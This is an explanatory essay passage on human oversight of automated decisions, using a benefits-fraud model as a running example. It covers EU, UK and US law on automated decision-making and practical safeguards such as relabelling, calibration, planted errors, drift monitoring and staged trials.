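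A claimant may also want someone who can answer for the decision, listen to an objection and change the result. A reviewer who can do these things is useful even if they catch few errors. But a caseworker who signs a file after three seconds hasn't learned enough to explain the decision.

Having to answer for a decision may even make people better at checking. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. So the responsibility that Elish sees as a way of shifting blame can also give a caseworker a reason to read the file, if the office allows time for it.

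## What the law counts as human involvement

The office may also be acting illegally if the caseworker doesn't have time to read the file. In the European Union, software may not take certain decisions about people on its own, so an organisation that uses it may have to show that a person took part. Laws differ on what counts as taking part. A law can require that a person be present, that the person be able to disagree, or that somebody examine the learned rule. An office can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

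### Decisions by software alone

The EU's main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a claimant's payments clearly meets the requirement for serious effects, but an inquiry that leaves the payments running may not.

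The EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions, so nobody has to invoke the "right" it describes. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money to pay the rent. The office would therefore need a law that authorises its system. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which legislators may pass such a law.

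Where an exception applies, people must still be able to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. But these safeguards can come after the decision, so a claimant whose payments the software lawfully stopped may have no money until somebody answers the complaint.

Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities agreed in 2018, an organisation cannot escape the prohibition just by having someone sign each decision, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A caseworker who spends three seconds on each file would probably fail this test, though a regulator would need the office's time records to know.

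Article 22 does not mention a loop, and it fits awkwardly with the definitions based on what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose inquiries open automatically unless the caseworker objects within a day, and the caseworker is ill. The claimants who lose their payments that week seem to have received solely automated decisions, even though a person had the power to object. If the caseworker had read their files and chosen not to object, the decisions would probably not count as solely automated. The arrangement is the same either way, so the legal answer seems to depend on whether somebody considered the case.

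### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this prohibition and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

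Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended accounts flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data-protection regulators, dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022.

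The French regulator's account of the Uber case, *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The timing matters because a driver who is blocked for two weeks loses that income even if an appeal succeeds.

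This finding holds whether or not the suspended drivers had cheated, so even a fraud detector that was always right would apparently have broken the same rule. It also holds regardless of how Uber built the software. A programmer can write a single line of code that removes drivers whose average rating falls below a set number, while detecting detours may well take a learned model. Neither regulator distinguishes between these two kinds of software in its summary.

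Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal. It also calls the fine disproportionate, pointing out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority hasn't published a total. The fine also reflects the size of the company. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo puts that cap at about €1.78 billion for Uber, so this fine is roughly 46% of the maximum.

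Uber says its current policies include human review and a way for drivers to contest a suspension. The regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. The fine doesn't settle how well the new reviewers judge the cases the software flags.

### A score that is already the decision

The Uber case is easy in one respect, because the regulator found that no human took part in the decision. Article 22 is harder to apply when a person decides but nearly always follows a score. The Court of Justice considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

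SCHUFA gives banks and other clients a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender rejected a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

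The Court disagreed and found that all three conditions were met. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Its effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. So if a lender gives the score a determining role, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

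Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The benefits office calculates its own scores, so the gap matters less there, but the broad meaning of "decision" could still apply. If the caseworker opens an inquiry for all 500 claims that score above 0.8, a court might conclude that the score determines the outcome, though the caseworker may have read every file carefully and agreed each time. As a score becomes more accurate, a conscientious reviewer will agree with it more often and will increasingly appear to contribute nothing.

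The office could also make the caseworker look more independent without changing who gets investigated. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, which sends the caseworker 1,200 claims, and tells them to pick the 500 with the highest scores. The caseworker now follows the model's flag in 42% of cases instead of 100%, but the same 500 people face inquiries. A court would have to ask how the caseworker chose the claims, as well as how often they disagreed with the model.

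### Explaining the rule "actually applied"

People subject to an automated decision also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. If the organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

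The words "actually applied" set a strict standard. A separate explanation added to a complicated model may not meet it for every claimant because, as Rudin pointed out, such an explanation can't always match what the model did.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An office can find this out by altering the claim and running the model again, even if it cannot read the model. This can reveal things that a held-out test misses. In the fraud example, all the model's possible settings agreed with every label, and all of them give a score of 0.98 to a claimant who filed online without an employer's confirmation. If the model learned to flag missing confirmations, the office can tell the claimant that a confirmation would have lowered the score to 0.02. If it learned to flag online claims, a confirmation would have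 changed nothing but filing on paper would have lowered the score to 0.02, and the claimant would have good reason to object.

Such explanations are weaker for a system that groups claims without labels. When the office measured lateness in weeks, k-means put the claimant who had an income of 22,000 and filed three days late in the low-income group. The office could truthfully explain that an income above about 30,500 would have put this person in the other group. That explanation would not reveal that the person was in the low-income group only because of the unit, since the unit isn't part of the claimant's data and varying the data doesn't expose it. A description of the procedure ought to include the choice of unit, but the office would have to realise that it mattered.

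These two rulings come closer to addressing the learned rule than Article 22's test of human involvement does, but each explanation covers only one person. A claimant can learn that filing online raised their score, but not how many other people it affected.

German law restricts the rule more directly. The SCHUFA judgment quotes Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires the data behind a credit score to be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method and bans scores calculated only from a person's address. An auditor can check compliance with the ban from a list of the model's features, without observing any reviewer. The referring court seriously doubted that Paragraph 31 was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

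### A change to Article 22 that is still pending

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A lender that relies on the contract exception currently has to argue that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could have read the application. The amendment would make clear that a lender can use the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

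The EU has not adopted this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that any line of the text can still change before then. For now, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

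### Oversight and training data in the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The benefits office's model would probably count as high-risk.

Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

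This requirement goes well beyond having a person present, but it covers what the overseer is able to do, not whether they correct errors. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were competent to classify the recordings and free to reject the AI's advice, but most of them failed to notice that the AI had stopped working. Telling a reviewer about automation bias is also much easier than preventing it.

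If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Suppose the office likewise required two caseworkers to agree before opening an inquiry into any of the 500 flagged claims, and assume the invented rates from the break-even calculation. If their mistakes were independent, they would spare 128 of the 200 claimants who don't deserve an inquiry, compared with 80 for a single caseworker. They would also wrongly drop about 18 of the other 300, compared with nine. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because two people who see the same misleading score may well make the same mistake.

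Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing. This includes how they collect and prepare it (for example, by labelling it) and what they assume it measures. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers also have to look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

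Such a review would uncover some of the problems with the office's labels. Stating what the label is assumed to measure might show that "fraud" means only that an investigator concluded there was fraud. This duty could also catch mistakes like the one in the health systems' algorithm, which used the cost of care as a measure of the need for it. Checking whether the data is representative might show that all the honest claims came on paper. But an office could do all of this and still not know which of several equally accurate rules its model had learned, because Article 10 is about the training data.

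Checking for bias often requires information that data-protection law restricts, such as a person's ethnic origin. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, such checks serve a substantial public interest. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use this information to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other systems. The benefits office could therefore, where strictly necessary, test whether its model treats ethnic groups differently instead of waiting for the supplier to do it.

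The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 14, which were due to apply to systems like the office's from 2 August 2026. According to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's overview, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble gives the lack of finished technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until the new dates, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

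### Newer tests in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These articles, in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), have applied since 5 February 2026. They count a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rule that token review does not count as human involvement is therefore in the British statute itself, while in the EU it comes from guidelines.

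The British articles don't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This seems to address the SCHUFA situation, since a reviewer who has little besides a score will find it harder to show a meaningful contribution. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. A future government could use this power to tighten the test or approve a fairly superficial form of review.

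The other change matters more to claimants. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. Britain generally allows them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Britain keeps the prohibition mostly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British benefits office that looked only at income, household size and changes of address could apparently let software suspend payments, so long as claimants could complain afterwards. If it also used medical records, it would need the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis that meets stricter conditions.

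Colorado, by contrast, adopted rules in November 2026 that presume a score influenced the decision if the person deciding had seen it, so the claimant does not have to prove what the caseworker was thinking. The presumption also fits the evidence on automation bias, which affected even the most experienced radiologists.

An organisation might respond by hiding the score from its reviewers. In the benefits office, this would achieve little by itself, because the caseworker receives only files that the model has flagged. A caseworker who knows this can infer that the score was high. To get an independent judgment, the office would have to mix in unflagged claims without telling the caseworker which were which.

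California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, concerns employers' use of automated systems in decisions about workers, so it wouldn't help someone whose benefits had stopped.

### Does it matter how the system was trained?

The European, British and Colorado provisions require someone to check different things:

| Provision | Was a person involved? | Could the person disagree? | Does anyone examine the learned rule? |
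|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Yes, under the guidelines on token review | Only as it affected one person, through the right to an explanation |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Probably, since the involvement has to be meaningful | No |
| Colorado's presumption | It applies when a person has seen a score | No, the score counts as an influence anyway | No |
| AI Act Article 14 | Yes | Yes, this is its main concern | Only what the system can and can't do |
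| AI Act Article 10 | No | No | The data behind it, but not the rule itself |
| German Paragraph 31 | No | No | Which data the score uses |

Most of the checks concern the human reviewer. This makes sense because legislators can define a reviewer's powers more easily than an acceptable rule for every lender and hospital. Another article of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, which means testing how they perform. Even so, an organisation could satisfy every provision in the table without knowing how its model would treat a kind of household that has never applied.

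None of these provisions distinguishes between systems trained with labels and systems trained without them. Article 22 refers only to "automated processing", which covers an outlier score as well as a fraud score, and would also cover a rule that a programmer wrote by hand. The British articles are equally general. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court noted that the agency compares a person with a group of similar people who have behaved in a certain way, but it didn't ask whether analysts had defined those groups or a computer had found them.

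Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to such a distinction because it mentions labelling, but only as one example of how developers prepare data. Its duties on the data's origin, assumptions and biases apply to unlabelled data too. Article 10 instead distinguishes systems that developers train on data from systems that they don't, for which only the duties on test data apply.

Treating both kinds of system alike prevents an organisation from escaping the rules by changing its training method. But the same right can help some people less than others. If the office's model gives a claimant a high fraud score, the claimant can contest it by proving that the declared income was correct. The grandmother who has taken in four children can't contest an outlier score this way, because her household really is unusual. She can only argue that being unusual is no reason to stop her payments, so she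 needs a reviewer with the power to disregard a score that correctly identifies her household as unusual.

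## Safeguards proposed for each kind of system

A reviewer with that power could protect the grandmother, but could do little for a claimant whose score is high because investigators mislabelled similar claims years ago. The caseworker would see only the score and the file, neither of which would show the mistake. Different weaknesses therefore need different safeguards. Some have good evidence behind them, while others are mostly advice.

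### Wrong and disputed labels

The office can have three investigators judge each old claim separately, and keep every verdict with the investigator's name. When they split, the office could train the model on the split instead of the majority's answer. If two of the three found fraud, the label becomes q = 0.67, and the loss becomes

−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p, the model's probability of fraud, equals q. The model therefore learns to score such claims at about 0.67 instead of 1, below the office's threshold of 0.8. The office can also see whether one investigator is stricter than the others on the same files.

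Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of training in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They collected about 50 judgments on each of 10,000 small photographs and trained image classifiers on the spread of answers. These classifiers performed better on pictures from other collections, and on pictures altered to fool them, than classifiers trained on single labels. Few offices could collect 50 verdicts per claim, and even three would mean 9,000 readings for the office's 3,000 claims. Extra investigators also don't help with a misconception they all share, because they will agree with each other.

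Relabelling a random sample is cheaper. Suppose a second investigator re-examines 200 of the 3,000 claims without seeing the original verdicts and disagrees with 16 of them, or 8% (95% interval about 5% to 13%). If the second investigator is right each time, about 8% of the original labels are wrong. The model's 4% error rate in the held-out test is then much less reassuring, because a model that differs from those labels on only 4% of claims must be repeating the investigators' mistakes on at least 4% of claims.

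The office should add extra claims labelled "fraud" to the sample. Only 300 of the 3,000 claims have that label, so a random sample of 200 would include about 20. Even if half of all fraud labels were wrong, those errors would produce only about ten disagreements, or 5% of the sample, which sounds tolerable. Relabelling also can't recover lost evidence, for example when an employer has closed and can no longer be phoned. When the two investigators disagree, the second may be the one who is wrong, as the conflicting relabellings of ImageNet suggest.

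Documentation preserves what the system's builders knew. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) gives dataset makers a list of questions to answer, such as who labelled the data, what is missing from it and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document on a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. A good datasheet for the office would record that every honest claim in the training data came on paper, so a new operator could guess that the model might be biased against online claims.

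Developers often leave the information an operator needs most out of their model cards. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the least often filled in, while the training section was filled in most often. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft guide from the body that coordinates the world's financial regulators, adds that a card may describe how a supplier built a model but not how a bank can safely fit it into its own systems.

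### Rules that agree on every label

The office can find out which of several rules a model has learned by testing the model on invented claims for which the rules give different answers. One online claim with an employer's confirmation is enough to distinguish the three settings of the fraud model that agreed on all 3,000 labels.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method for testing language software. Testers specify how the output should behave when they change the input. For the office, a tester might specify that filing online instead of on paper should leave the score unchanged, and that adding an employer's confirmation should never raise it. A Microsoft team used the method to find new faults in a product it had already tested extensively. In an experiment, practitioners who used the method wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and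 found almost three times as many faults.

Such a statement applies to every claim at once. With 20 yes/no features, 524,288 pairs of claims differ only in how the claimant filed, and a computer can check them all. But somebody has to think of the statement first, as with any test of a suspicion. The office also needs to be sure how a feature should affect decisions, which is harder for one such as household size that may legitimately matter in some claims.

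### Passing uncertain claims to a person

The office can let the model decide the claims it is sure about and pass the rest to a caseworker. To set the limits, the office has to put numbers on what it stands to lose. Suppose it rates the harm of a wrongly opened inquiry at 1,000, a missed fraud at 500 and the cost of a caseworker's review at 50. Assume for the moment that the caseworker is always right. The expected costs then depend on p:

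| Model's probability of fraud | Leave the claim alone (500p) | Open an inquiry automatically (1,000(1 − p)) | Send it to a caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.98 | 490 | 20 | 50 |

If the caseworker makes no mistakes, review is the cheapest option when p is between 50/500 = 0.10 and 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. If the caseworker gets a tenth of claims wrong, whatever the score, a review costs 50 + 0.1 × (500p + 1,000(1 − p)), and the range shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.89. An office should therefore send fewer claims to a less reliable reviewer.

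The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are fraudulent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident, and that a simple correction fitted to held-out labels removed most of the problem. But the correction reflects only the kinds of claim that were labelled. If the model has learned to flag online claims, it gives an honest online claimant a score of 0.98, and the software opens an inquiry without consulting anyone. The model gives intermediate scores to claims that resemble both the fraudulent and the honest claims in its training data, and these are not necessarily the claims it gets wrong.

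### Groups that depend on the analyst's choices

A system trained without labels cannot be scored against held-out answers, but the office can still check whether its groups stay similar when the choices behind them change. It can rerun the clustering with different units, with a random half of the claims, and with one more or one fewer group, then measure how similar the results are. A common measure, the Rand index, is the share of pairs of claimants that both groupings put together or both keep apart.

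The four claimants from the earlier example make six pairs. Measuring lateness in days groups A with C and B with D, while measuring it in weeks groups A with B and C with D. The two groupings agree on only two pairs, A and D, and B and C, which both keep apart, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. An index this low is a sign that the groups may come from the office's choice of unit rather than the claimants' behaviour.

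Rerunning the method can discredit a grouping, but a stable result doesn't show that the groups mean anything. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that, with enough data, a grouping is stable whenever the formula that the method minimises has a single best solution, whether or not the number of groups suits the data. If the claimants' incomes are spread evenly from 10,000 to 50,000, for example, k-means will split them into two groups near 30,000 on every random half of the data, although no natural groups exist.

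People have to decide what each group means, preferably before its name appears in anyone's file. The office could have two analysts independently name the groups after looking at random members of each, rather than only the most typical ones. A third person who has seen only the names would then sort some new claims. If that person's answers differ from the computer's, the names are misleading.

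Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) ran a similar test in *Reading Tea Leaves* on software that sorts words into topics without labels. They added an unrelated word to each topic and asked people to find it. Models that did better on the standard statistical measure sometimes produced topics that made less sense to people, so a good score can't replace human review. A name can pass this test and still be misused. For example, everyone may agree that a group consists of people with low incomes, but that doesn't justify investigating them.

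### Shortcuts learned without labels

Once researchers know which shortcut a network uses, they may be able to remove it. Kauffmann and colleagues had found that CLIP compared pictures partly by the text in them, so they found and removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map is a part of the network that reacts to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. This repair changes the shared network, so people who have built classifiers on it don't have to retrain them. The researchers applied a similar repair to the detector of manufacturing defects, which had relied on very fine detail.

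A repair of this kind fixes one shortcut in one network. SimCLR and Barlow Twins didn't rely on the logo in the truck pictures, but both were influenced by the presence of people when comparing photographs of fish. When the researchers tested only on pictures with people in them, so that a person's presence was no longer a clue to the type of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. Removing CLIP's text detectors doesn't help those networks, and it could make CLIP unsuitable for someone who needs it to recognise road signs.

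Designers can sometimes build a system to rely less on a shortcut. The defect detector added up squared differences between pixels, and it became more robust when the researchers used fourth powers instead. Suppose a scratch changes one pixel by 10, while irrelevant texture changes 200 pixels by 1 each. With squares, the scratch adds 100 to the score and the texture adds 200. With fourth powers, the scratch adds 10,000 and the texture still adds 200. But fourth powers would make a faint stain spread over a large area harder to detect.

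An operator needs a way to tell that a detector has a problem. In their earlier study of anomaly detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues used image collections in which each defect was already marked, and compared the marks with the areas that had produced the detector's score. One detector ranked defective toothbrushes as more anomalous than good ones 96% of the time, but the match between the marks and the areas behind its scores was only about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also found that combining several types of detector worked better than using one, because the types have different weaknesses. A detector that was poor at finding faults in metal grids was the best of three at finding faulty screws. Combining detectors helps less when they all share a weakness, and checking them against marked defects requires a form of labelling.

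### Unusual claims and guilty claimants

Security companies have long used people's verdicts to improve systems that look for anomalies. In *AI²* (2016), Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues described a system that searched a company's computer logs for attacks. Each day it showed the most unusual events to an analyst, who marked each as an attack or harmless. The system trained a model on those labels and used it alongside the outlier search to choose the next day's events. On 3.6 billion log lines, it detected about three times as many attacks as the outlier search alone, with about a fifth as many false alarms.

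This is an old result, but the design would suit a benefits office that starts with no labels. Its weakness is that the analyst never sees an attack that both models classify as ordinary. The office could reserve perhaps 50 of every 500 inquiries for claims picked at random.

Until the office has such labels, it can limit how it uses outlier scores. A score could send a claim to an investigator but never reduce or stop a payment, and the office could enforce this by keeping scores out of the payment software. The reason for this limit is that the score measures only how unusual a claim is. If investigators find fraud in 40 of the 500 most unusual claims, an automatic penalty would have punished 460 innocent people.

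Inquiries can still do harm under this rule. The grandmother's household will be just as unusual next year, so she may face the same questions every spring. An investigator who knows that software picked the file may also look harder for something wrong. The office could reduce repeat inquiries by recording why it cleared her and exempting her until her circumstances change.

### Reviewers who stop checking

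Caseworkers can record their own judgment before they see the score, which is meant to keep them from simply following it. The evidence for this is mixed. It didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. But Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, including one where they decided first. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though they liked the most effective designs least.

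Recording the first judgment is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the final one, because it lets the operator measure how the score affects accuracy. If caseworkers' first answers are right 80% of the time and their final answers 70%, the score is making them less accurate, which an office that keeps only final answers can't detect.

Another way to measure vigilance is to plant errors. Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then records whether the screener notices. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors makes them less rare, so it may keep people alert as well as test them.

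The benefits office could invent 50 claims that don't deserve an inquiry and mix them with the year's 500 real claims. If the caseworker catches 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. That is precise enough to reveal a caseworker who checks nothing, but not to rank two careful ones. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator, suggests a related method, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, but it offers no evidence on how well this works. Planted errors also represent only the mistakes somebody thought to plant, and staff who feel tricked may start looking for the plants instead of reading the files.

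The ICO tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. This is useful, but an office that checks only overrides will greatly overestimate its reviewers' accuracy. In the earlier break-even example, the caseworker dropped 89 of the 500 flagged claims and was right about 80 of them. An auditor who read only those 89 files would conclude that the caseworker was right 90% of the time. Of the 411 claims the caseworker approved for inquiry, 120 didn't deserve one, and the review was supposed to protect those claimants. A random sample of 100 approvals would turn up about 29 such claims.

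Someone other than the caseworker should audit the caseworker's approvals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between using an AI system and overseeing it. In their hospital example, radiologists use a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits their diagnoses, and a safety officer monitors whether the tool gets worse over time. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends that staff not monitor systems they designed. Separating these roles removes a conflict of interest, but each person may come to assume that someone else will catch the problem. The overseer also depends on records that the reviewers and the software produce.

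Some safeguards concern how reviewers' work is organised. The ICO advises giving reviewers a manageable caseload, and the Financial Stability Board suggests rewarding them for the quality of their decisions. When Faas and colleagues had people check an AI's grading, participants preferred to focus on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistake they knew the AI made, rather than check every answer. They also wanted contact with others doing the same job. The researchers used these preferences, along with workshops and research on job satisfaction, to develop twelve recommendations for designing oversight software. A separate experiment would be needed to show that happier reviewers catch more errors.

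### Systems that run without a reviewer

When nobody checks individual decisions, an organisation can still limit the damage the system does. The office's model flags about ten claims a week, so the office could set its payment software to suspend no more than 15. If a fault made the model flag everyone, 15 people would then lose their payments that week instead of about 192. The Financial Stability Board suggests similar limits for AI agents in banks, such as requiring two people to authorise any transaction above a set amount. An agent can accidentally avoid this check by splitting a large payment into several small ones, so the bank also needs a limit on the total.

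If a model is kept fixed, earlier test results still apply to it. But a fixed model gradually becomes outdated, so some regulators approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan listing their intended changes, how they will test each one and what effects they expect. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The controls must cover more than the model, since a new program for shrinking photographs was enough to spoil the defect detector.

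The office can also monitor whether incoming claims still resemble the training data. Lenders often use the population stability index,

Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of current cases in category i and bᵢ is its share in the training data. If 10% of the training claims came online and 30% of this year's do, the index is 0.2 × ln(3) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. Lenders commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. For telephone claims, which have a share of zero in the training data, the formula gives infinity, so any new channel should set off an alarm.

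The alarm doesn't show whether the decisions have become worse. Online claimants may be just as honest as before, and then a good model needs no change. Fraudsters may also adopt a new trick while the shares of online and paper claims stay the same. Only outcomes can show whether decisions have become worse, and they arrive late and mostly for claims that somebody investigated.

Some failures happen too fast for monthly monitoring to catch in time. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the trading within minutes. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the bank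 is considering kill switches for AI trading.

Shutting a system down helps only if it can safely be off. If the benefits office turns off its fraud model, claimants still receive money, which is tolerable for a week. If it turns off the system that pays them, they can't buy food. The ICO suggests preparing a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing in advance how long it can be used. Shutdowns could also do harm in markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank of England's concern that many AI agents might react to the same information and amplify a fall in prices. If all the agents' shutdown switches tripped at once, buyers might disappear just when they were most needed. An automatic switch also won't trip when a model steadily wrongs four people a week.

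For those people the remaining safeguard is an appeal, with repayment of what they lost. Appeals bring in facts that the model never had, and each successful one gives the office a corrected label. But they help only people who learn of the decision, understand it and have the energy to fight it. Suppose 200 claimants face undeserved inquiries, a quarter of them appeal and every appeal succeeds. The office will correct and record 50 errors and miss the other 150. An auditor should therefore not treat a low number of appeals as a sign that the system is accurate.

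A legislature can also ban a use. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or their personality. It allows software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. A ban has the advantage of not requiring an audit of the learned rule, but whether this one applies depends partly on what a person contributes, which again raises the question of whether that person is really assessing anything.

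### Proof before reliance

Ben Green would require institutions to prove that their oversight works before they rely on it. The public could examine an agency's evidence, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process before adopting the system. Currently, an agency usually only has to state that a person will be involved.

The benefits office could meet the demand for evidence fairly easily. It could run the fraud model for several months without stopping anyone's payments, recording what the software would have decided alone and what the caseworker would have decided with it. Investigators would then establish the truth about each claim. In the earlier example, the caseworker reduced wrong results among 500 flagged claims from 200 to 129. If the office randomly assigned each flagged claim either to the software alone or to a caseworker using it, it would need about 340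 claims in total, or about eight months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Green's proposal is the strongest of those discussed here, because it measures how well reviewers perform instead of assuming it. But caseworkers who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully than they do two years later, so the office would have to repeat the measurement, for instance with planted errors. A trial of a few hundred claims also can't show how reviewers would handle a failure that happens once in ten years. An agency could object that nobody demanded such proof of the caseworkers who decided claims without software. The fairest response is to include unaided decisions in the trial, since the office might find that its old procedure was worse than either alternative.

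### Accountability for the whole system

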